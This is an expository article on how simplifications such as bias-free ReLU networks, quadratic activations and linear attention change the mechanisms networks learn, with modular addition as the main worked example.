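# When Simplifying the Architecture Changes Which Mechanism a Network Learns

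## What theorists simplify, and what counts as the same mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of error on example data. The mechanism of a trained network is the procedure by which it turns an input into an output. Nobody writes this procedure, so researchers have to find it by inspecting the trained network or by proving results about training. Such proofs are hard for the architectures that people actually use, so theorists study simplified ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) explain in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that simplified models are tractable and their lessons may hold in general, so it matters which lessons extend to the complicated case. Only some do, and which ones depends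 on the part that the theorist removed, the training data, and how much two networks must have in common to count as having the same mechanism.

### The standard parts

The simplest network with a hidden layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

f(x) = Σₕ vₕ σ(wₕ·x + bₕ).

A two-layer network is named for its two sets of weights. Each hidden neuron h multiplies the inputs by its weights wₕ, sums the results and adds a learned constant bₕ, called the bias. The activation function σ converts this total, the preactivation, into the neuron's activity, and vₕ sets how much that activity adds to the output. The usual σ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If σ(z) = z, the two layers collapse into a single matrix multiplication, and the network is linear. The bias shifts the point where a neuron's response bends. For example, max(0, x − 3)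 starts to respond at x = 3, while a neuron with one input and no bias can bend only at x = 0.

An attention layer works on a sequence of positions, each of which holds a vector xᵢ (standing for a word, say, or a number). It updates position j by mixing in material from the other positions:

outⱼ = xⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ W_V xᵢ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ) and sᵢⱼ = (W_K xᵢ)·(W_Q xⱼ) / ρ.

Here W_K, W_Q and W_V are the learned key, query and value matrices, and ρ is a fixed scale. The query-key score sᵢⱼ measures how well position i matches position j. The exponentials and the division, together called softmax, turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, alternates attention layers with two-layer networks called MLPs. It usually also includes a normalization step such as LayerNorm, which rescales the vector at each position to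 a standard size.

### Six simplifications

Each of the following changes makes something provable, or at least readable, that the standard version hides.

- Without bias terms, and on suitably symmetric data, a two-layer ReLU network trains exactly as a linear network does, only more slowly. Zhang and colleagues could therefore write down its whole training curve in closed form.
- With squares in place of ReLU, which gives a quadratic network, the output becomes a sum of products of inputs, and theorists can average such products over a dataset exactly. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) uses this to predict the order in which wave-like patterns appear in the weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove which of several competing waves comes to dominate a given neuron.
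- Constant attention fixes all the weights aᵢⱼ at the same value. The layer then just adds the positions up, and a one-layer transformer reduces to a ReLU MLP, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, point out. Theorems about two-layer networks then apply to it.
- Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the scores themselves as weights. The name misleads a little, since the output is still a cubic polynomial in the input. But polynomials have averages that one can calculate, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, derive from them the exact predictor that training ends with.
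- Merging the key and query matrices means training one matrix in place of the product of W_K and W_Q. For linear attention the merged layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network, whose training has only two sets of resting points and, for some datasets, an exact solution over time.
- Leaving out normalization buys legibility more than theorems. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used no LayerNorm in their small transformer, so that, to a good approximation, one fixed matrix carried neuron activities to outputs and they could read each neuron's contribution off it.

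Theorists still make these simplifications. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) replaces softmax with linear attention and merges keys with queries, both expressly to make the analysis possible. Whether a simplification is safe can depend on the amount of training data. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares merged and separate matrices after training. With plenty of data, both reach a similar diagonal structure, which is the optimal one, but with little data neither does, and the separate matrices end with lower error on new prompts.

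### Modular addition

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, modular addition, which means computing a + b and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2. The complete dataset has p² pairs, so a researcher can check a network on every possible input. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769.

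The network receives each number as an arbitrary label: a vector with a one in a single slot and zeros elsewhere, which the network may first convert into a learned vector, the number's embedding. It returns a score, or logit, for each of the p possible answers, and the highest score counts as its prediction. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Trained networks nevertheless tend to place the numbers on circles, with a at the point

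(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)).

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go once round the circle in their usual order. With k = 17 and p = 59, each step from a to a + 1 moves 17/59 of the way round. Frequencies k and p − k trace mirror images of the same circle, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies when p is odd. A network usually has several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in their main network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

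The same waves show up in individual neurons. When He and colleagues trained a bias-free ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on p = 23, each neuron's 23 input weights, one for each number j, fell almost perfectly on a curve of the form α cos(2πkj/p + φ), with one frequency k per neuron. Such a neuron is called a single-frequency neuron; α is the height of its wave, and φ, the phase, is the wave's horizontal shift. All 11 possible frequencies occurred among the 512 neurons, and within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle. Researchers find k and φ with a discrete Fourier transform, which splits any list of p numbers into cosine waves.

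Training does not always produce the clean wave. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron, trained alone on the full table without weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero), need not settle on one frequency. Any explanation of why neurons in wider networks do must therefore include the network's width and the details of training.

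### Four levels of agreement

Two networks can agree at four levels: their outputs on the data, the algorithm that produces those outputs, the geometry of their hidden activity, and their training path, meaning the order and manner in which the weights reached their final values. A claim that a result carries over from a simplified network to a standard one means little unless it specifies the level.

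Agreement in outputs is the easiest kind to establish, and it can be checked without looking inside the networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe networks that agree only in their outputs. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed some transformers by hand to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, and others to look for duplicates by counting. All 600 networks, 100 variants of each of six designs, were at least 96% accurate, so it would be hard to tell from the outputs alone which ones sort.

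"The same algorithm" is harder to define, because it depends on how finely one describes the steps. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, draw a comparison with breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph outwards from a starting point. One programmer may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue, but both have written breadth-first search. At that coarse level of description, they fit all the known solutions of modular addition under one template. Zhong and colleagues describe the steps more finely and count at least two different algorithms. For this reason, Sun and Toneva tie every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction, and they show that defining sameness without one has pathological consequences.

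An algorithm is also distinct from its circuit, the particular weights and neurons that carry it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes circuits as graphs of components that act on one another across layers to produce a behaviour. Two such graphs can differ in size and still perform the same steps. Sun and Toneva discuss earlier work on the Pythia family of language models, in which larger models need more components to complete sentences with the right name, though the interpretation stays the same.

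Geometry is the arrangement of the hidden activity, meaning which inputs lie close together and what shape they form as a whole. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use two-layer linear networks to show that this geometry can vary widely while the outputs stay the same. Multiplying the first layer's matrix by any invertible matrix Q and the second layer's by the inverse of Q leaves the output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. For example, a network might pass the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) through unchanged, with their hidden vectors at a right angle. A Q that sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) and leaves (1, 0) alone reduces the angle to 45 degrees, and the second layer undoes the shear. At the coarse grain, both networks follow the same procedure. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a task's hidden vectors in the outline of an elephant without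 changing the output. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden layers can read them out differently, so a match at one level does not guarantee a match at the levels below.

Merging the key and query matrices in linear attention can change which algorithms the network uses during training while leaving the final one approximately the same. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with merged and separate matrices on in-context linear regression, where the network must predict the label of a new input from example pairs in the prompt and a hidden linear rule made the labels. Both ended up performing approximately least-squares regression. With merged matrices, the loss stayed flat and then fell once, abruptly. In the simplest version with separate matrices, it fell in as many steps as the inputs had dimensions (four in their simulation). On each plateau between falls, the network performed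 a cruder regression along only the directions in which the inputs vary most.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is to swap a component after training without changing the weights. He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in their trained network with other activation functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to 4.1% with z itself and 3.6% with z³, about what guessing among 23 answers would give. So the trained weights do not depend on ReLU specifically, which is good evidence that a quadratic network can use the same solution. It is not evidence that a network trained with squares from the start would find that solution, because a swap tests the outputs and the algorithm but not the training path.

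To ablate a component, researchers remove it or replace its activity with an average, then measure the effect on performance. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the key frequencies from their transformer reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compute its faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as the share of the full model's performance advantage over a fully ablated model that the circuit retains. This score depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically lower scores when the replacement activity comes from another prompt than when it is an average over prompts.

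Ablation can also understate what a component does. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons per model accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict, while other components opposed them even in the intact model. As the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this opposition shrank and then changed sign, which hid part of the damage.

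Many explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and tried every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on hidden activity and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted, and both passed perfectly. A successful ablation therefore shows that a part is needed or that a circuit suffices, but not which mechanism the network uses. A simplified and a standard network that both pass the same causal test may still work differently.

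A third approach trains many networks from different random starting weights, or seeds, and compares their hidden representations statistically, which guards against generalizing from one odd run. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks on modular addition and recorded which input pair (a, b) excites each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs for constant and for trained attention were very close, though still statistically distinguishable, and the researchers use this as part of their case against Zhong and colleagues' claim of different algorithms. Such comparisons need caution, because the elephant example shows that hidden geometry can be nearly arbitrary. But Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions of a linear network with the smallest weights all share one geometry, up to rotation and reflection,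 so a comparison should be more informative for networks whose training keeps weights small. Comparing whole sets of networks also helps. On the list-checking task, Sun and Toneva's similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

Finally, one can test a formula from the simple model on the standard one, but the test needs a rival formula for comparison. Zhong and colleagues restricted a constant-attention network to one of its circles and compared all 205,379 of its output scores with two candidate formulas. The better formula accounted for about 99% of the variance. The wrong one still accounted for about 75%, which might have seemed a decent fit on its own. A fit to outputs also doesn't establish how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the predicted terms in the neuron activities too, and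 found that these terms explained more than 90% of the variance along the relevant directions.

A formula for the training path has to match a curve over time. Zhang and colleagues predicted the loss at each plateau for linear attention with separate matrices, and their predictions matched simulations of linear attention. They then trained softmax attention and found the same pattern in the number of drops. The loss dropped once with merged matrices and several times with separate ones.

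## ReLU networks without bias terms

Removing the bias terms deletes one number per neuron, and theorists often treat it as a convenience. In a two-layer network it rules out a whole class of functions. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on bias-free networks, prove this from one identity:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

When z is positive the two halves add up to z, and when z is negative they cancel. Substituting the identity into the formula for a two-layer network without bias terms gives

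f(x) = ½ (Σₕ vₕwₕ)·x + ½ Σₕ vₕ|wₕ·x|.

The first term is linear. The second is even, meaning it has the same value at x and −x. An odd function has opposite values at x and −x, so if f is odd, the even term must be zero everywhere and only the linear term remains. The only odd functions a two-layer bias-free network can express are therefore linear, however many neurons it has. Basri and colleagues had proved this in 2019 with harmonic analysis, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The argument here is shorter and works for any inputs. It also works for the leaky ReLU, max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, where the two coefficients become (1 + α)/2 and (1 − α)/2.

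The second restriction is positive homogeneity, which means that f(ax) = a f(x) for any positive number a. Without bias terms, scaling the input by a scales every preactivation by a, and ReLU preserves that scaling. Along any ray from the origin, the output therefore changes linearly with distance, starting at zero.

A small example shows both restrictions at work. Take the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, with their cubes −8, −1, 1 and 8 as targets. A bias-free network with one input has only two slopes to set, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The least-squares slope on the positive side is (1·1 + 2·8)/(1² + 2²) = 3.4, and the negative side gives the same value. The best fit is the line 3.4x, which predicts 3.4 and 6.8 where the targets are 1 and 8. With bias terms, four neurons fit all four points exactly:

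f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 6 ReLU(x − 1) − 6 ReLU(−x − 1).

The first two neurons produce the line x, and the other two steepen it to a slope of 7 beyond 1 and −1.

### Training at half speed

A limit on what a network can express doesn't determine how it trains. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer bias-free network trains like a slower linear one, but their theorem requires the data to be symmetric in two ways. The inputs x and −x must occur equally often, and the target must be odd, meaning that the label of −x is minus the label of x. The four cubes meet both conditions, as does any odd target with Gaussian inputs centred on zero.

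The proof begins with the updates to a single neuron. A ReLU neuron is active only in the half of the input space where wₕ·x > 0, and only inputs in that half change its weights. In a linear network, two averages over the data determine every update: the input covariance Σ = ⟨xxᵀ⟩ and the input-output correlation β = ⟨yx⟩. The products xxᵀ and yx stay the same when (−x, −y) replaces (x, y), so under the symmetry condition their averages over any such half equal their averages over the whole dataset. For the cubes, the mean of x² is 2.5 and the mean of xy is 8.5 over both the full set of four points and the two positive points alone.

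Training starts from small random weights, so the output is close to zero at first and only β matters. Both layers grow exponentially in the direction of β, but half as fast as in a linear network, because each neuron is inactive on half of the data. By the end of this phase, every neuron's input weights are nearly a multiple of one unit vector r. Zhang and colleagues idealize this as wₕ = vₕr. They also assume that the positive and negative output weights have equal sums of squares, which becomes accurate for wide networks with random starting weights.

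With these two assumptions the even part of the function disappears. Neurons with positive vₕ respond where r·x > 0, and together they output r·x times the sum of their vₕ². Neurons with negative vₕ respond on the other side, where they output r·x times the sum of theirs. The two sums are equal, so the slope is the same on both sides and the network computes a linear function. The training equation for the first layer reduces to

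τ dW₁/dt = ½ W₂ᵀβᵀ − ¼ W₂ᵀW₂W₁Σ,

where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weight matrices and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. A linear network has the same equation with both fractions replaced by 1, and the second layer's equation changes in the same way. Rescaling absorbs the fractions. If the ReLU network's weights start √2 times as large as the linear network's, then at time t they are √2 times what the linear network's weights were at time t/2, and the two networks compute the same function at those times. The two assumptions continue to hold as training proceeds, so the match never breaks down.

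The theorem covers square loss and logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems. In simulations that started from ordinary small random weights, which satisfy the assumptions only roughly, the rescaled weights differed from the linear network's by less than 0.3%. This is about as close as one simplified network could come to matching another in outputs and training path.

The closed-form training curve comes from a known exact solution for linear networks, which applies when the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The general formula is long, but with a single input it reduces to an S-shaped curve. For the cubes, once the weights have aligned with β, the slope u obeys τ du/dt = u(8.5 − 2.5u). From a starting slope u₀ this gives

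u(t) = 3.4 / (1 + (3.4/u₀ − 1) e^(−8.5t/τ)).

If u₀ is 0.01, the slope reaches 1.7, half its final value, at t = 0.69τ, compared with 0.34τ for a linear network. Both networks end at the least-squares slope of 3.4. With logistic loss and linearly separable classes, the network's direction converges instead to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest data points.

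Zhang and colleagues use this equivalence to explain some earlier findings about ReLU networks. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues proved that bias-free leaky ReLU networks converge to a linear maximum-margin classifier on linearly separable data if the data include a mirrored copy (−x, −y) of every example. The copies create the symmetry that the theorem requires, and linear networks were already known to reach that classifier. On a task with no linear solution, adding the copies can prevent the network from learning something it might have learned from the original data. Earlier work on Gaussian inputs with a linear target had also found that ReLU networks trained about half as fast as linear ones, and the theorem shows that the factor is exactly two.

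### Data without the symmetry

Real datasets are never exactly symmetric, so the effect of small asymmetries matters. Zhang and colleagues took six labelled points in the plane and moved one of them a distance δ from its symmetric position. The ReLU network's loss first followed the linear network's, then stayed on a plateau while the network computed a nearly linear function. The plateau lasted for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ, after which the network found a nonlinear solution. The final decision boundary passed close to the data points, so small changes to the inputs would probably change the network's predictions.

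*Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies symmetric inputs whose labels are a linear function plus independent noise. Above a certain number of training examples, the network converges to the least-squares line and never fits the individual noisy labels, although it has enough neurons to do so. Averaging over more examples shrinks the asymmetry that the noise introduces. Not fitting the noise is an advantage when the goal is to learn the underlying rule.

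On other datasets, a single linear network is a poor model of the ReLU network, but several together can be a good one. When the dataset consisted of two orthogonal inputs, Zhang and colleagues found that each neuron's weights aligned with one of the inputs, and that changing the weights along one direction had no effect on the other. The loss fell in two steps, whose timing and size matched those of two linear networks, each trained on one input. With more inputs, all orthogonal, the ReLU network behaved like two linear networks, one trained on the examples with positive labels and the other on those with negative labels.

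The division by sign reappears in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), which follows individual neurons more closely. In its analysis, a neuron first turns towards an average of the inputs that activate it and whose labels have the matching sign. Neurons with the same sign can therefore first turn in different directions, depending on which inputs activate them. After some neurons have fitted their share of the data, the others continue with the rest.

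XOR is the more surprising case, because no linear function can separate its classes. In its usual form, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have one label, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the other. The target is even, so the absolute-value part of a bias-free network can represent it, for example as ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|. On a four-point dataset of this kind, the ReLU network's loss curve nearly coincided with the combined curve of four linear networks, each trained on one point. So even when linear theory describes a network's training path well, the network may not have learned a linear function.

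Neither restriction affects modular addition, because its inputs are vectors of zeros and ones. The negative of an input never occurs, and no two different inputs lie on the same ray from the origin. A bias-free ReLU network can therefore learn the wave-based solution without contradicting the theorem.

### What depth restores

A third layer is enough to lift the restriction on odd functions. Zhang and colleagues give the example

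g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)).

Replacing x with −x swaps the two outer terms, so g is odd. It isn't linear, because g(1, 0) = 1 and g(0, 1) = 0, but g(1, 1) is 0 rather than their sum, 1. In their experiments, a deep bias-free network learned to classify an odd, fan-shaped arrangement of points that a two-layer bias-free network could not.

Adding layers does not remove positive homogeneity, because each layer preserves the scaling. A bias-free ReLU network of any depth must output twice as much at x = 2 as at x = 1, so the best fit to the four cubes is still 3.4x. Deep bias-free networks also cannot separate an inner group of points from a circle around it, because the answer depends on distance from the origin. Practitioners sometimes want this scaling property, for instance in image denoisers. The same argument does not carry over to bias-free language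 models, because they also normalize their activations.

Deep ReLU networks can learn nonlinear functions even from symmetric data, so the half-speed theorem does not extend to them. They still partly resemble linear networks when the target is linear. As *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) recounts, deep linear networks learn the strongest components of the relation between inputs and outputs first. With a single output there is only one such component, and training from small weights leaves each weight matrix with approximately rank one, so its rows are nearly multiples of one another.

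Zhang and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks from the same starting weights as the linear network and found that the first and last layers were nearly the same as the linear network's. The middle layers had rank two. Their weights followed the linear network's pattern where its weights were positive and were close to zero where its weights were negative. This creates two separate channels, one for inputs with r·x > 0 and one for inputs with r·x < 0. Because all the weights between the hidden layers are non-negative, the ReLUs after the first receive no negative values to remove, and the whole network computes a linear function.

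The researchers prove that if this arrangement arises exactly, it persists, and training from then on matches that of a deep linear network apart from constant factors. Their simulations support the conjecture that it does arise. Proving this would require explaining how neurons align early in training, and the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extending such results beyond two layers as widely open.

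### Putting the bias terms back

*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports experiments in which bias terms made ReLU networks train more like linear networks, although the results above might suggest the opposite. On nonlinear problems, the networks' hidden activity had a linear-like structure early in training, but the two kinds of network later diverged. Bias terms also strengthened the preference for features tied to simple tasks. The early linearity appeared in image classification too.

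The two findings are compatible because they concern different data and different stretches of training. On symmetric data, a bias-free ReLU network matches a linear one throughout training, so bias terms cannot bring it any closer. They can only let it eventually depart from the linear solution, as the cubes require. Without the symmetry, neurons with different active halves learn from different averages, which opens a gap between the ReLU network and the linear one that bias terms can reduce. The workshop result is evidence about early training on asymmetric data and doesn't show that the final function is linear.

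Part of the reason may be that networks tend to learn a constant first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes an early phase in which a general bias that does not depend on the input dominates the responses. An output bias makes such a constant easy to learn. According to *Position* (2025), the last layer's bias in its linear models approaches its final value exponentially, without the slow start of weights that multiply one another. A linear network and a ReLU network with output biases could thus both spend the first part of training learning the same constant. But the 2024 paper also finds the constant phase in networks without bias terms, where correlations in the inputs can produce it. A shared constant also would not explain why the hidden activity looks linear.

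An older result suggests that bias terms may hardly matter. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, studied one-input networks whose bias terms start at zero, the default in two widely used software libraries. A neuron with input weight a and bias b bends at x = −b/a, so every bend starts at zero. To fit a curve on the positive side, training has to move some bends there. In one run with 16 neurons and 300 data points, no bend moved farther than 0.2 from zero, while the nearest data lay beyond 0.5, so the network fit one straight line to the negative data and another to the positive data.

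This happens because the output weights change much faster than the bias terms. With standard starting weights, the output weights of a wide network are small and respond strongly to training, so they soon set the two slopes correctly. If the slopes alone already give the best pair of lines, almost no gradient remains to move the bends. Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that in the most favourable case, with probability approaching one as the number of neurons m grows, the hidden bias terms move by only about m^(−3/2) over all of training.

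The theorem applies only if no data lie too close to zero, the training steps are small, and the best-fitting line on each side of zero passes through the origin or very near it. One dataset that meets these conditions has the inputs −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 with labels −1, 2, −1, 1, −2 and 1. The best-fitting line on each side is zero everywhere. Six neurons could fit all six points, but a wide network trained by gradient descent will, with high probability, do no better than outputting zero.

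These six points also satisfy the symmetry condition of Zhang and colleagues, and the best bias-free fit to them is zero. So the network with bias terms fails in the same way as the network without them, although it could express the right answer. For the cubes, however, the lines through the positive and negative points are 7x − 6 and 7x + 6, which pass 6 below and 6 above the origin. So the theorem does not apply, and there is a persistent error that only the bias terms can correct.

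Holzmüller and Steinwart's result is compatible with the workshop paper's for a similar reason. The workshop experiments were in the rich regime, where weights start small and change a great deal, and bias terms affected the training path. In the older theorem, the weights start larger and barely move, so the bias terms have almost no effect. Both papers describe networks that act linearly in some respect, but one describes a pair of lines with different slopes, which is not a linear function, and the other describes a resemblance to a linear network that holds only early in training.

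"Linear" can also describe how a network depends on its parameters rather than on its input. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) fixed a network's weights at random values and trained only its bias terms. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive on any training input, this amounts to linear least squares, with the patterns of active neurons as the features. The share of neurons that switch shrinks towards zero as the network widens. The network can still be a highly nonlinear function of its input x. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, 2025) shows that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region. The bias terms therefore do little in Holzmüller and Steinwart's setting because of the starting point and the data, and Holzmüller and Steinwart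 suggest spreading the initial bends at random to avoid this.

### Bias terms and the margin

The half-speed theorem doesn't apply when bias terms are treated as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Replacing x with (x, 1) in this way lets a bias-free network express everything that a network with first-layer bias terms can, which is a common defence of bias-free theory. But the theorem's symmetry condition always fails for these inputs, because the negative of (x, 1) is (−x, −1), which never occurs in the data.

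The extra input also changes the maximum-margin solution, as Zhang and colleagues warn. Consider a linear classifier for two points, (1, 3) with a positive label and (1, 1) with a negative one. The widest margin comes from the horizontal boundary x₂ = 2, which is at distance 1 from both points. The standard method finds this boundary by minimizing the size of the weights on x₁ and x₂, without counting the bias. If the bias is instead the weight of a third, constant input, it also counts towards the size. The solution then becomes the sloping boundary x₂ = x₁ + 1, which is only 0.71 away from each point.

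In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. Earlier theorems show that long training of such networks with an exponential-type loss leads towards a solution that keeps the sum of squared weights small for a given margin, though this may be only a local optimum. With bias terms, multiplying every parameter by the same factor no longer generally scales the output in this way. In v ReLU(wx + b) + c, for example, multiplying v, w and b by √2 doubles the first term, but c must be multiplied by 2 to double the whole output.

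In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) extend the theory to networks whose parameters need different factors. They prove that, in the limit, training keeps small only those parameters with the largest factor, which in this example means the output bias c alone. The theorem assumes that the network cannot separate the classes without these parameters. They conjecture that when it can, training discards them and applies the same rule to the parameters with the next-largest factor. The conjecture seems more relevant than the theorem to wide networks with hidden bias terms, since a hidden neuron with zero input weights can supply a constant without c.

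Kunin and colleagues show that the uneven treatment can make a classifier fragile. Their test case has no bias terms but produces the same imbalance by making some coefficients of a linear classifier single parameters and others products of several. The task is to separate two balls of radius r, with centres at distance 1 from the origin on opposite sides. An ordinary linear classifier leaves a gap of 1 − r between its boundary and the balls. For the uneven version in their experiment, the formula gives a gap of about 0.30 at r = 0.6, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary one. When the balls shrink to r = 0.5, which should make the task easier, the ordinary classifier's gap grows to 0.5 but the uneven classifier's gap falls to zero.

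## Squares in place of ReLU in modular addition

On modular addition, the same weights can give the right answer with either ReLU or the square as the activation function, even though the square, unlike ReLU, returns the same value for −3 as for 3. The reason follows from a few lines of trigonometry.

### How a quadratic neuron adds

Consider a single-frequency neuron with frequency k, and let ω stand for 2πk/p. Its input weight for the number j is α cos(ωj + φ). In the network that He and colleagues trained, the two numbers share these weights, so the pair (a, b) produces the preactivation

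z = α cos(ωa + φ) + α cos(ωb + φ) = 2α cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

The last factor depends on the sum a + b, but it turns through only half the angle it should. Take p = 23 and k = 1. Pairs that add up to 5 and pairs that add up to 28 have the same answer, yet the half-angle wave has opposite signs for them. Squaring removes the sign. By the identity 2cos²t = 1 + cos 2t,

z² = 2α² cos²(ω(a − b)/2) [1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)].

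The angle has doubled, so the wave in the bracket now depends only on the remainder of a + b. Its phase has doubled too, from φ to 2φ.

The output weights have to convert this wave into scores for the p possible answers. If the output weight for answer c is β cos(ωc + 2φ), with the same doubled phase, the neuron adds the following amount to the score of c:

α²β cos²(ω(a − b)/2) [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

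The useful term is cos(ω(a + b − c)). It does not contain the neuron's phase φ, and it is largest when c is the correct answer. The other two terms depend on φ and amount to noise.

### How ReLU produces the same wave

The identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, which exposed the limits of bias-free networks, also connects ReLU to the square. Write t for the half-angle ω(a + b)/2 + φ. Then

|z| = 2α |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| |cos t|,

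and |cos t| has the Fourier series

|cos t| = 2/π + (4/π) [(cos 2t)/3 − (cos 4t)/15 + (cos 6t)/35 − …].

The leading wave is cos 2t, or cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ), which is the same wave that squaring produces. The cos 4t wave is a fifth as large as this one, and the cos 6t wave is less than a tenth as large, so for this purpose the absolute value behaves approximately like a square.

The unwanted terms from ReLU average to zero if the network has many neurons at each frequency, with evenly spread phases. Multiplying cos 4t by the output wave cos(ωc + 2φ) gives waves whose phases shift by 2φ and 6φ, and multiplying the linear part z/2 by the same wave gives shifts of φ and 3φ. Only cos 2t leaves a term without φ, which is again cos(ω(a + b − c)). ReLU and quadratic networks can therefore follow the same algorithm. Only the strength of the signal differs, since it is scaled by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| under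 ReLU and by the square of that factor in a quadratic network.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, prove this argument for ReLU networks built by hand from ideal waves, in which each of the two input numbers has its own weights and random phase. They show that a neuron then contributes (4/(3π²)) cos(ω(a + b − c)) on average, and that the probability of a correct answer approaches one as the network widens. Their bound is very loose. For p = 113, it gives no useful guarantee below roughly nine billion neurons, while the networks they trained had 2,000. The proof shows that ReLU networks can perform modular addition, but how efficiently they do so has to be measured in trained networks.

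### How the neurons vote

He and colleagues trained a 512-neuron ReLU network on all 529 pairs for p = 23, using AdamW (a training method with built-in weight decay). Each neuron had a single frequency, and the phases were evenly spread, as the derivation requires. When the researchers plotted each neuron's output phase against twice its input phase, the points lay on the diagonal, which shows that the neurons also had the doubled phase. The waves were all of similar height, so no neuron dominated. To test how evenly the phases were spread, the researchers averaged the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over the neurons of one frequency, and every average was close to zero. They report the same patterns for other values of p, provided the network is wide enough.

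A single neuron is an unreliable adder even without the noise terms, because the factor in a − b can shrink its output to almost zero. With p = 23 and k = 1, a quadratic neuron responds to two numbers that are 11 apart with less than half a percent of its full strength. A neuron with k = 2 responds to the same pair at 98% of its full strength. Zhong and colleagues had already identified this dependence on a − b as the method's weak point. The network compensates by summing many neurons with different frequencies and phases, which He and colleagues describe as majority voting.

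They calculate the result of the vote exactly for a quadratic network with equal numbers of neurons at every frequency, equal wave heights and balanced phases. Up to a positive constant, the score of answer c is

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 with p = 23, the correct answer 11 scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 16, which are twice 3 and twice 8, score 4.75, and all the others score −1.

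The false peaks also come from the factor in a − b. Since cos²(ω(a − b)/2) equals ½ + ½cos(ω(a − b)), multiplying it by the signal produces extra waves that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b. These peaks rise half as far above the background as the true peak. With ReLU's factor, they rise only about a third as far as the true peak. They don't change the answer in either case, and once the weights are large enough, the softmax that converts scores into probabilities gives almost all the probability to the correct answer.

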